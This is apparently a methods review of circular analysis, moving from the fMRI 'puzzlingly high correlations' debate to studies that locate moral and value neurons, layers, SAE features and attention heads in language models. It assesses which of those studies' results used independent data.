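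The articles' methods sections rarely explained where the numbers came from, so Vul and colleagues emailed the authors. They asked whether the reported figure came from one voxel or an average of several, how the voxels were chosen, and whether the same data were used for both steps. They received answers about 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had calculated a correlation for each voxel, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues' *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations…"* (2009) counts 78 correlations above the ceiling, of which 66 came from non-independent analyses like these.

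Vul and colleagues showed how easily the method produces spurious correlations by comparing the temperature on Adak Island in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept the stocks with the strongest correlations and averaged them, which gave a correlation of −0.87.

The method can also create apparent differences between groups. In a study of jealousy, researchers chose one brain area because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and another because its activity correlated with jealousy in women. The correlation in the first area was 0.88 for men and −0.03 for women. In the second, it was 0.88 for women and −0.07 for men. The gap between the sexes may therefore come from how the areas were chosen. Comparing two language models at a layer chosen for one of them has the same problem.

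### Inference or estimation?

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), replied that their critics had misdescribed the procedure. In their account, researchers make a single inference: they test every voxel, correct for the number of tests, and conclude that certain areas have a nonzero correlation. The correlation and scatterplot they then report only describe that result and let readers check whether one outlier produced it. They argued that the critics' survey had asked researchers how they plotted their data, and that the critics had mistaken the answers for descriptions of how the researchers made their inferences.

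The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman, commenting on the dispute in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, found this account of the usual procedure compelling. They wrote that with a proper correction, the conclusion that a correlation exists still holds, but the reported correlation is "radically inflated". They also questioned how useful this conclusion is, because so many things affect blood flow in the brain that, with enough people, they would expect significant correlations almost everywhere.

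The defence works only if researchers treat the correlations as mere description, so Vul and colleagues checked the literature. They found a 2005 paper, co-written by Lieberman, that compared a brain area with a questionnaire as predictors of how accurately people sense their own bodies. It reported that the brain area accounted for 74 per cent of the variance, "nearly five times" the questionnaire's 16 per cent. This is a claim about the size of the effect, and it compares a figure inflated by voxel selection with one that involved no such selection.

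Even the claim that a correlation exists depends on correcting properly for multiple tests. Vul and colleagues simulated a threshold that several articles had used, with the settings from the social exclusion study, and found that pure noise passed it nearly every time.

### Selection or small samples?

Yarkoni (2009) raised a different objection in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreeing that the correlations were too high but blaming small samples. Suppose that a researcher chooses ten brain regions by anatomy before seeing any activity, and that the true correlation in each is 0.4. She scans 20 people and uses a threshold of p < 0.005 to allow for the ten tests. Her chance of detecting the correlation in any one region is 13 per cent. A correlation must reach about 0.6 to be significant, and the significant ones average 0.69, which overstates the effect by more than 70 per cent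 even though she followed every recommendation about independent regions.

This example also involves selection, but at the end, when the researcher pays attention only to the significant regions. If she reported all ten, their average would be about right. The two explanations are compatible because the bias is the standard error, which depends on sample size, multiplied by a number that depends on selection. Vul and colleagues accepted that small samples make the problem worse. In their survey, the studies with correlations of 0.8 had 12 participants on average and at most 16.

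Yarkoni's example means that when a researcher measures chosen neurons on fresh prompts, the new estimate is unbiased only if she reports it whatever the result. Publishing it only when it is significant is a second round of selection, which reintroduces bias.

Yarkoni also described how a weak, widespread relationship can be mistaken for a strong, local one. Suppose that neuroticism has a true correlation of 0.3 with activity in half the brain. A study of 20 people will probably detect only a couple of small areas, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80. In the earlier example of 10,000 neurons that all had a true *d* of 0.2, about 110 passed the threshold. A researcher could easily describe these 110 as a small, specialised group of moral neurons, although every neuron in the model had the same true effect.

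### What each side conceded

None of the commentators disputed that the correlations were inflated. Lazar, in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations…"* (2009), noted that the problem is a type of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to fMRI. Vul and colleagues traced it to at least 1950, when the psychologist Edward Cureton picked test questions for their ability to predict an outcome he had generated at random. The test appeared highly valid when he evaluated it on the same data, and he dismissed all validity figures obtained this way as nonsense.

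Vul and colleagues also conceded that they had been wrong to call any correlation impossibly high, because the ceiling applies to the expected value and a single sample can exceed it by chance. They accepted that most studies had corrected properly for multiple tests and so had probably found nonzero correlations, and that their own simulations with pure noise might have suggested otherwise. Nichols and Poline, in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations…"*, had objected that the paper even demanded that authors retract or restate their results.

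The size of the inflation remained unsettled. Lieberman and colleagues estimated it from the gap between independent and non-independent correlations in the survey, and argued that it was modest. Vul and colleagues rejected this method because inflation varies between studies with sample size, threshold and true effect. They knew of only one reanalysis with unbiased methods, in which a correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56 and the share of variance explained fell from 66 to 31 per cent. One case can't establish a typical figure, but the remaining effect was far from zero.

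In 2010, five participants from different sides of the argument wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). Each answered the same 14 questions in at most 100 words. They then wrote down their points of agreement, which were that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, that inference from non-independent analyses is never acceptable, and that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. They disagreed about whether to print circular estimates. Kriegeskorte and Vul would leave them out, while Nichols would allow them with a clear label.

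Nichols also objected that the remedy takes too much time and money, which is a serious argument when a study requires scanners. "Life is too short and research budgets too limited" to scan one group of people to find an effect and another to measure it, he wrote, so researchers have to choose between the two.

The five authors also agreed that what counts as independent data depends on the claim. New scans of the same people are enough for a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general requires scans of new people.

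Circular analysis continued after the agreement. Makin and Orban de Xivry included it in their 2019 list of ten common mistakes. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a systematic review of 86 imaging studies of language recovery after a stroke, cites ten studies that used circular regions of interest. Eight of them defined a region in one group of people and then compared that group with another in that region, as in the study of jealousy.

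### Known facts presented as discoveries

Retesting on fresh data removes the bias that comes from selecting on noise, but a result can replicate perfectly and still add nothing to existing knowledge. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls this circular analysis of knowledge, as opposed to circular analysis of noise. A researcher proposes a new feature of the brain and tests it against a weak null model, one that omits a known fact already implying the feature. The test almost always succeeds, and the researcher reports the feature as a discovery.

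One of his examples is the claim that the brain is a "small world", a network with many tight local groups and short paths between distant parts. Anatomists already know that the sensory and motor areas of the cortex form clusters, and a network of connected clusters is automatically a small world. Studies usually compare the brain with random networks that lack these clusters, so the brain will almost always differ from them.

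Rubinov recommends testing against a benchmark model instead, which reproduces everything important that researchers already know and is otherwise random. He illustrates this with a toy brain network that has an invented feature, a "controllable core", with a score of 3.02. Random networks with the same number of connections at each node but without the known clusters have a median score of 2.72, which makes the feature significant (p < 0.01). When the random networks also have the clusters, their median rises to 3.00 and the feature is no longer significant (p = 0.36), because the clusters account for the apparent discovery.

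He evaluated papers published in ten journals over five recent years and judged that 56 per cent contained at least one such analysis. From this he estimates that the problem affected more than three thousand studies across the field in a decade. He calls this a rough figure that could be too high or too low, and he did not assess how much the error mattered in each paper. The estimate also depends on his view of what the field already knew, which is easier to dispute than whether a study used the same scans twice.

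A study of values in a language model could make this mistake even if its statistics were sound. Neurons that only track how unpleasant a text is would separate cruel scenes from neutral ones in every new batch of prompts. A benchmark would therefore need scenes that are just as unpleasant but involve no wrongdoing, such as a painful illness.

### Brains and networks as objects of statistics

The conditions that caused trouble in imaging also exist in research on language models. A sparse autoencoder can have about as many features at a single layer as a brain scan has voxels, and researchers keep the few that respond most. They often select these features using a small set of prompts because good prompts are scarce, as willing participants are in imaging.

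In one respect, selecting units by their activity is harder to avoid in a language model than in a brain. An imaging researcher can choose the amygdala from an atlas before seeing any activity, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard a purely anatomical choice as safe. Language models have no comparable atlas. A researcher can fix a layer in advance or reuse units that an earlier study found in the same model, but neuron 2,051 of one model has no counterpart in another.

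Measurement, however, is far better in language models than in brain imaging. A voxel gives a noisy reading of blood oxygen around many cells, whereas a researcher with access to a model's weights can record every activation exactly. She can therefore follow the first part of the 2009 rule with little effort and publish the results for all units, not just the best ones.

Exact measurement also removes a warning sign. The ceiling of 0.75 existed because both measures were noisy. If a researcher correlates a model neuron's activation with people's ratings of how wrong each story is, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling rises to √0.8, or about 0.89. A correlation of 0.85, which would have looked suspicious in a brain scan study, falls below this ceiling and would not look suspicious here.

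A second scan of the same person looking at the same pictures contains new noise, so imaging researchers can use odd-numbered runs for selection and even-numbered runs for measurement. A language model given the same prompt twice produces the same hidden states, apart from tiny rounding differences, so researchers need new prompts to get independent data. New prompts cost far less than scanning a second group of people, which makes Nichols's objection much weaker for language models.

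Testing a language model on new prompts is like taking new scans of the same person. The results can support a claim about that model, but a claim about language models in general requires testing other models, just as a claim about people in general requires scanning other people.

The last difference is that a researcher can switch off a single neuron in a network and run the same prompt again, which no scanner allows. This gives much better evidence about causes, but she still needs fresh prompts, because she can also choose neurons for the size of the change they produce and then report that change on the same prompts. Complete access also doesn't guarantee understanding. Rubinov cites a study that applied popular neuroscientific analyses to ideal data from a computer chip and found that they could not explain how the chip worked.

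## Where selection enters studies of values in language models

Researchers studying values in a language model usually make several selections in a row, and they may use different texts for each one. One paper can therefore contain both independent and circular results, so for each reported number, readers need to check which data the researchers used for selection and which they used for measurement.

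Yu and colleagues write out their selection rules as formulas, which makes this check unusually easy. They looked for the five moral foundations in seven base models, which are trained only to predict text, and in the instruction-tuned version of each.

### Directions from vignettes, layers from Reddit posts

They built a direction for each foundation at every layer from one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl who smirks when a stranger drops a phone. A language model expanded a published set to 1,325 vignettes, with 216 to 242 for each foundation and another 216 about breaches of social convention, and experts reviewed the additions. In a check, 39 raters judged the behavior in the new vignettes to be about as wrong as in the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). The researchers also ran each vignette through the model ten times and averaged the results, but this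 adds no independent data.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to build the directions. This is a better test than holding back some of the vignettes, because the vignettes all have the same format.

Yu and colleagues measured separation by projecting each post's hidden state onto the direction and comparing the scores of posts about the foundation with those of a comparison group. They describe the comparison group in one place as all posts without the foundation's label and in another as "social norm" posts. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores (the average distance one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's) divided by the pooled standard deviation. It equals Cohen's *d* if the two groups' scores have the same spread and shape.

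For each model and foundation, the researchers calculated the separation at every layer, dropped the layers where posts about the foundation scored lower than the comparison posts, and reported the highest value left. This is circular because they used the same posts to choose the layer and to measure the separation there. Across the 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the reported values range from 0.16 to 0.71. At 0.16, a random post about the foundation would outscore a random comparison post about 55 per cent of the time, and at 0.71 about 69 per cent.

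Dropping the layers with the wrong sign matters as much as taking the maximum. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way at 33 per cent of layers, averaged over the foundations. For fairness and sanctity, they pointed the wrong way even at the peak in the model's last layers. Yet the paper includes both among the 35 combinations of model and foundation that it presents as evidence that base models separate all five foundations. Even a direction unrelated to its foundation would usually have the expected sign in at least one of the 32 layers, so a positive value in every combination is weak evidence by itself.

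### How much could the best layer add?

The bias depends on the number of posts. Yu and colleagues started with 61,200 and kept only those with a single, high-confidence label, but their description of the dataset doesn't include the number they kept. The table below gives the expected overstatement for several possible numbers, assuming a model whose 32 layers all separate the posts equally well.

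| Posts per group | Standard error | Overstatement if layers' errors are independent | Overstatement if they correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The last column is probably more realistic. By that estimate, choosing the layer would add about 0.04 with 500 posts per group, which is a quarter of the weakest reported separation but only 6 per cent of the strongest. With 100 posts per group, it would add more than half of the weakest reported separation.

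Yu and colleagues also published the curves for every layer of all 14 models, which show where the bias is likely to be worst. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation grows steadily from the early layers to the last ones and never changes sign. Picking the highest point of such a curve adds almost no bias, so that model's 0.71 for sanctity is fairly secure. In the Llama-3.1-8B base model, the curve for loyalty oscillates around zero through the late layers, so its highest point depends much more on chance. The evidence is therefore good that some base models separate some foundations, but weaker that all seven separate all five.

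The researchers checked their results with two other measures, Cohen's *d* and the probability that a post about the foundation outscores a comparison post (known as AUC). Across the 35 combinations, these correlated with the original measure at 0.998 and 0.975. But they were calculated from the same posts at the layers already chosen, so any chance error that raised the original measure would raise them too. The check shows that the choice of measure hardly matters, but it doesn't test the choice of layer. Choosing a new layer for each measure would have been worse, since each would then have been reported at its own maximum. The simplest remedy would be to choose the layer using half of the posts and measure on the other half.

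Selection can also strengthen a finding when it biases the measurement in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues compared the foundations with one another, again taking the layer with the largest separation for each pair. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, with separations between 0.06 and 0.27. Taking the maximum inflates these numbers, so the true separations are probably even smaller. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that models divide morality into "multiple, irreducible" dimensions.

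### Before and after instruction tuning

Yu and colleagues studied the effect of instruction tuning by comparing the base and tuned models at the layer where the base model best separated a foundation. They fixed the layer so that a shift in the location of the peak would not look like a change in its strength. However, choosing the layer where the base model performed best biases the comparison in its favour.

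Increases are therefore more trustworthy than decreases. Care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, despite the bias. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations fell, by between 0.09 and 0.34. If there were few posts, selection could explain a good part of the smallest fall, but it could hardly explain the largest. The curves for all layers allow a fairer comparison, between each tuned model's peak and its base version's peak. The tuned Llama and Mistral models still have higher peaks, while the tuned Qwen2.5 models have lower or similar ones.

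One of the paper's results on tuning involves no choice of layer, because it uses every layer, including those that the best-layer rule discards. The share of layers where a direction points the wrong way fell from 33 to 4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B.

### Ten features for every foundation

Yu and colleagues next looked for SAE features that match the directions. At each layer where they had an SAE, they ranked the features by cosine similarity to a foundation's direction and kept the top ten, out of about 131,000 in two of the models. They reported the average similarity of these ten and compared it with a random baseline.

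A fair baseline has to select the ten best-aligned features in the same way. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. But the ten of 131,000 random directions most similar to a given direction would average about 0.06, four standard deviations above zero. The paper describes its baseline as the expected alignment between SAE features and an arbitrary direction. This could mean the average over the ten best features for that direction or over all features. If it means all features, some of the reported gap comes from selecting the top ten.

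The researchers named the features using separate text, which avoids naming a feature after the vignettes used to find it. They searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most, and five people who knew the theory checked the interpretations that assigned a feature to a foundation, correcting about 8 per cent. Some of the names still fit poorly. One "fairness" feature responds to the strength and quality of scientific studies, and one "authority" feature responds to mentions of assistants, including an assistant professor.

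No feature received a confident loyalty label, which the researchers attributed to the limited number of documents. The ranking still selected ten loyalty features at each layer, as it would for any direction. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the sum of the ten changed the model's answers about loyalty more than steering with the loyalty direction did. These features may represent loyalty and the labelling missed it, or steering may change answers about loyalty in some other way. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

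### A steering layer chosen by its effect on the questionnaire

In the steering experiments, the models answered the MFQ-2, a standard moral foundations questionnaire, on a five-point scale. At each layer, Yu and colleagues added each direction at seven strengths, from −20 to +20 per cent of the hidden state's typical length at that layer, and fitted a straight line to the change in score against strength. They kept the layers where the line sloped upwards and accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation (*R*² ≥ 0.9), then chose the one with the steepest slope. The slope they report comes from the same answers they used to choose the layer, so this result is circular.

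Chance enters here through the choice of questions, not through variation between runs as in the usual account of the winner's curse. The researchers calculated scores from the model's probabilities for each answer, so repeating the experiment would give the same slope. But a layer may do best partly because of how these particular items are worded, and other questions about care or loyalty might favour a different layer. Detecting this would require a different questionnaire.

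In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, at least one layer met the criteria, and the researchers flagged the two exceptions. They did not steer with random directions, so this success rate has no baseline for comparison. A small push usually changes a model's output roughly in proportion to the size of the push, so even an arbitrary direction could produce seven points close to a line. With every layer available, the slope needs to be positive at only one of them. The paper notes that an *R*² of 0.9 with seven points gives a p-value below 0.002, but that calculation treats departures from the line as random noise, which these answers do not contain.

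A good fit doesn't imply a large effect. The paper reports a slope of 0.13 for the base version of Mistral-7B. At the greatest strength, 0.2, this changes the score by about 0.03 points out of five. The tuned version has a slope of 2.62, which changes the score by about half a point.

With each method at its best layer, steering with SAE features gave a steeper slope than steering with the direction in 17 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had SAEs for only every fourth layer and so had fewer layers to choose from. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the features at the greatest strength also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.6 for the direction.

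The separate searches also led to different layers of the same model. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the Reddit posts separate mainly in the final layers, the match with SAE features peaks at layer 15, and the MMLU check applies steering at layer 14. Each layer has its own direction, so the care direction that best separates posts is a different vector from the one that best steers answers.

The best evidence from steering is a test on other questionnaires. Yu and colleagues built a steering direction from authority to care and used the MFQ-2 to choose the layer. They kept that layer when they gave the models a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and one question about political views. Steering towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader scores, the scores changed as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, or 76 per cent.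 Political views changed as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

However, the 84 cases are far from independent. One of the broader scores is the average of universalism and benevolence, and the other overlaps with tradition and conformity. Most of the six outcomes moved in the right direction in ten models and in the wrong direction in three, with one model split evenly. If each model were a coin toss, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 9 per cent of the time. Changes were also counted as correct regardless of their size. One has a slope of 0.001, which moves an answer on a six-point scale by at most 0.0002. This test is not circular, and it gives much weaker support than the 68 successes out of 70.

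### Value vectors from 26,334 queries

Han and colleagues built their directions from far more data, using 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. They had each model answer the messages twice, once normally and once with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5 per cent of the time on a sample of 300. Han and colleagues then used the difference in average hidden states to compute an "intrinsic" vector for the normal answers and a "prompted" one for the instructed answers.

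They chose the steering layer with the highest average score on Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) across ten steering strengths. Their first main result is the gain on the same questionnaire, which at the chosen layers in Qwen2.5-7B was 1.86 points on a six-point scale for intrinsic vectors and 2.44 for prompted ones. They also used the PVQ to compare ways of building the vectors, such as averaging over all tokens or only a few, so they had used it to make or test several decisions before measuring the result on it.

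Two features of the design limit the inflation. The researchers averaged over ten strengths, so one lucky combination of layer and strength could not decide the choice. They also set the strength using a different test, taking the highest value that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points.

The spread of the chosen layers indicates how much chance affected the selection. Each model had 20 choices, one for each value and type of vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, 19 of them fell between layers 12 and 15, and in Llama-3.1-8B all 20 fell between layers 11 and 14. This agreement suggests a real peak in the middle of the model, where picking the best layer adds little to the measured effect. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the choices ranged from layer 0 to layer 27. Its gains on the English questionnaire were also small, at 0.80 and 0.65 points, and the prompted vectors lowered the score at double strength.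 The choice of best layer in this model may therefore mostly reflect noise.

Han and colleagues then used the same settings on other tests. The PVQ thus serves the same purpose as a functional localizer in brain imaging, a separate task that researchers use only to find the region they want to study. The vectors also increased the expression of the target values on 2,973 invented dilemmas and on a benchmark built from real user queries. On MACHIAVELLI, which scores power-seeking and ethical violations, the prompted vector for power raised power-seeking by 11.3 per cent and the one for benevolence lowered it by 3.1 per cent. These results are the ones to cite because they are independent of the choice of layer.

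GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed a value more strongly, both when the vectors were built and when they were tested on the dilemmas. If it tends to count the word "success" as a commitment to achievement, that error would shape the vectors and also raise their test scores. The researchers repeated the judging with three other models. Agreement was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the overall trends were the same. MACHIAVELLI is the better safeguard because it was not designed to detect Schwartz's values.

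One of Han and colleagues' supporting analyses uses the same scores twice. Steering worked less well for values on which a model already scored highly, which they attribute to a ceiling on the scale. As evidence, they report correlations of −0.66 and −0.74 between the score before steering and the gain. But the gain is the later score minus the earlier one, so the earlier score is part of both variables. If the two scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. A ceiling effect is plausible on a six-point scale, but these correlations are weak evidence for it.

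### Which neurons are value neurons?

Han and colleagues used the model's weights to find "value neurons". Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. They projected these vectors onto the plane that contains the intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value, and kept the 15 per cent of neurons with the longest projections. Within the plane, they defined one axis for what the two value vectors share and one for each vector's distinctive part. They assigned a neuron to an axis's group if its projection lay within 30 degrees of that axis.

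The 15 per cent rule keeps 15 per cent of neurons whatever the vectors represent. The 30-degree rule is also loose. If projections pointed in random directions, one in six would fall within 30 degrees of each axis, so half would join some group. Random projections would not explain the relative sizes of the groups, however. Shared neurons were the largest group under all nine combinations of three percentages (1, 15 and 30) and three angles (15, 30 and 45 degrees). Reporting the whole grid is a good way to show that a result doesn't depend on one convenient cut-off.

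The researchers then multiplied the activations of the chosen neurons and gave the models the questionnaire. In Qwen2.5-7B, boosting the shared neurons raised the English score by 1.28 points, compared with 0.66 for the prompted group and 0.03 for the intrinsic group. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three groups had almost the same effect, between 0.34 and 0.39. The researchers had not used the questionnaire to choose the neurons, so this part of the test is independent.

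The evidence for naming these neurons after values is weaker. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the ten passages that activated it most, out of 50,000 web excerpts. Only 8.7 per cent of the neurons selected at the strictest percentage cutoff, and 5.0 per cent at the loosest, had descriptions with an identifiable connection to values. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three neurons top the shared lists for conformity and for power, and one of them responds to intervals such as "daily" and "monthly". Han and colleagues write that this model's shared neurons "reliably encode" the core of each value, and cite one for security that responds to risk and safety. That neuron is not among the three they list as most influential for security, two of which respond to names and the third to things that exceed a limit. Choosing the clearest example after reading the descriptions is also a form of selection,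 even though it involves no statistics.

Other studies select neurons by how they activate. Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) kept "moral neurons" that passed thresholds for consistency and difference in response. Both thresholds can inflate Cohen's *d* if a researcher calculates it from the same prompts. The consistency threshold can do this because it favours neurons whose measured spread is too small. Su and colleagues (2025) edited value neurons and looked for changes in what the model wrote. Han and colleagues describe their approach as priming the model with instructions to express a value. Editing gives a fresh measurement if the questions are new and the researchers fixed the number of neurons and the strength of the edit beforehand.

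### Labels written before the experiment

A researcher can also select neurons by descriptions that someone else wrote earlier. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, ran 54 moral prompts through Transluce, a platform that lists and describes the neurons that stand out on each prompt. The platform's developers had generated the descriptions from other text. The researchers labelled a neuron as ethics-related if its description matched a fixed rule, so its activity on the 54 prompts could not affect its label.

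About 5 per cent of the listed neurons had an ethics label. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the model's neurons would match the rule. The ranking within the lists is more informative. Ethics labels were about four times as common among the ten most active neurons as in the lists overall. For 47 of the 54 prompts, the listed neurons with ethics labels were also slightly more active on average than the other listed neurons.

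These 54 prompts provide far fewer than 54 independent observations, because 31 of them are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The ethics-labelled neurons were more active in all 31 of these and in 16 of the other 23. If each prompt were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

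Dasdan and colleagues also noticed that some prominent neurons had descriptions that echoed a prompt's setting, such as the lever in a trolley problem. They picked these examples from the results, and they apply their term for the pattern, "situational anchoring", only to the examples they document. They did not intervene on any neurons, and they leave it to future experiments to test whether the labelled neurons influence the model's verdicts.

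The table lists the main selection steps in the three studies with the most detailed procedures. Each verdict applies to a single result and concerns only whether selection and measurement used separate data.

| Study | Selection step | Measuring data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Foundation directions, built from vignettes | Labelled Reddit posts | Independent |
| Yu and colleagues | Layer with the largest separation on Reddit posts | The same posts | Circular |
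| Yu and colleagues | Base model's best layer on Reddit posts | The same posts, in the base and tuned models | Partly circular |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten SAE features most similar to each direction | The same similarities, against a random baseline | Unclear |
| Yu and colleagues | Steering layer with the steepest slope on the MFQ-2 | The same MFQ-2 answers | Circular |
| Yu and colleagues | Layer for the care–authority direction, chosen on the MFQ-2 | Schwartz questionnaire and political question | Independent |
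| Han and colleagues | Steering layer chosen on the PVQ, strength limited by MMLU | The PVQ | Partly circular |
| Han and colleagues | The same layer and strength | Dilemmas, benchmark of user queries, MACHIAVELLI | Independent, but the dilemmas share a judge with the vectors |
| Han and colleagues | Value neurons, chosen by weights and value vectors | The PVQ, with the neurons' activations increased | Independent for the choice of neurons |
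| Dasdan and colleagues | Ethics labels, from existing descriptions | Activations on 54 moral prompts | Independent |

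## Moral attention heads selected and tested on separate prompts

Measuring a unit on new text shows how strongly it responds, but not what it responds to. To study both, Liga and colleagues located attention heads that affect moral answers in 14 open-weight models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 14 billion parameters). They then tested the same heads on new prompts, many of which had nothing to do with morality.

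They started from an ambiguity in prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". A head that changes the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the need to judge someone's conduct, or to the word "morally". A head that responds to moral content should contribute more to judgements of theft than to judgements of bad manners. A head that is used for judgement in general should contribute equally to both, and one that responds to the word "morally" should contribute little when that word is removed.

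### How the researchers located the heads

The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's activity on one prompt into its run on another. Each item is a pair of phrases that differ in a few words, such as "lying to save innocent lives" and "lying to save your public face". The model's score for a phrase is the total probability of positive next words such as "acceptable" minus that of negative ones such as "wrong". The researchers ran the worse phrase with one head's output copied from the run on the better phrase, and recorded the change in score as that head's effect on the pair. They repeated this for every head; Llama-3.2-1B has 512.

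To search for the heads, the researchers compared the 73 original moral pairs, which end in "is morally", with 32 control pairs. The control pairs are about things such as the weather in Paris in summer or winter, and end in phrases such as "is typically". In each model, the researchers kept the ten heads whose average effect, ignoring its sign, was larger on the moral pairs than on the control pairs by the widest margin. *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025) had used moral pairs of the same form, but its only controls were neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is".

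### Three sources of false specificity

The search seemed to find moral heads almost everywhere. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the controls. But nearly every head in the model had a larger effect on the moral pairs, by a factor of 2.25 on average, so the comparison mostly measured a difference between the two sets of prompts. Liga and colleagues corrected for this by turning effects into shares:

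share of a head on a pair = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| of all heads on the same pair.

If something about the moral pairs doubles every head's effect, the total doubles too, and each head's share stays the same. A head's share rises only when its effect grows by a larger factor than the total. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked head's effect was 4.64 times as large on moral pairs as on controls, but its share was only 2.41 times as large. Raw ratios are especially unreliable when the effects on the controls are close to zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, the raw ratio was 87 and the ratio of shares was 3.8. Because shares always add up to one, they can't show whether moral pairs affect a model more strongly overall, but that is a separate question from whether certain heads specialise in morality.

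The controls were also a problem because they differed from the moral pairs in their endings, answer words and content. In a pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms, such as prudence and manners, which also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words. The average effect across all heads was only 1.03 times as large on the moral pairs as on these other pairs, so moral content did not explain the factor of 2.25. The pilot can't show whether the endings, the answer words or the absence of any conduct to judge made the original controls so different.

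The remaining problem was circular analysis, for which the clearest figures concern SAE features. Early analyses gave ratios of 17.85 and 19.56, meant to show how specific the top-ranked features were to moral content. When the researchers accounted for the selection, the ratios fell to 1.92 and 1.49, so circular analysis had inflated them by factors of about 9 and 13.

A later test found less inflation. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers removed features that separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms. This lowered the model's preference for the better version of moral pairs by 0.10 on the pairs used to select the features. When they selected on one half of the pairs and measured on the other, the drop was 0.054. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because selecting on half the pairs has less power and probably misses some features.

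The attention heads show a similar fall on new pairs. The share of Llama-3.2-1B's top head was 2.43 times as large on the original moral pairs as on the pilot's other norms. On new pairs, the same ratio averaged 1.12 for the top heads of all 14 models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.26. Selection probably explains only part of the fall, because the researchers also matched the new pairs more closely. In the pilot, the two versions of a pair differed more in wording for the other norms than for the moral pairs.

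### New pairs about other norms

For the main test, Liga and colleagues used 227 new pairs, which had played no part in choosing the heads.

| Kind of pair | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse version) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
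| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The matched controls, called normative pairs in the study, are the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs. They use the same four sentence templates as the moral pairs and also involve a judgement of what someone does. The two versions of every pair have the same number of tokens.

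A language model drafted the pairs, and people decided which to keep. Five annotators rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference between each pair's versions concerned each standard, without knowing what kind of pair it was meant to be. The researchers dropped 15 of the 242 rated pairs because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. Among the pairs they kept, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative ones.

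The researchers showed every pair both with and without "morally" at the end. Models seldom follow a bare "is" with a word of judgement, so in the main test the researchers put two fixed sentences first, one calling a day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre bad.

They wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible outcome before running any model on the new pairs. Their measure was the ten heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on normative pairs. If the whole confidence interval for this ratio lay above 1.5, they would call it a strong preference for moral content. If it lay between 0.8 and 1.25, they would conclude there was no meaningful preference. They did not look at any results until they had used the annotators' ratings to decide which pairs to keep. Fixing the range in advance matters as much for a negative result as for a positive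 one, because a researcher who sets it after seeing the results can call almost any ratio "about equal".

### The same heads for theft and bad manners

With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio across the 14 models was 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads had a slightly smaller share on moral pairs. Both intervals lie inside the range for no meaningful preference. Even without the word, the heads' share was four to five times that of ten heads picked at random, so they were not just detecting "morally".

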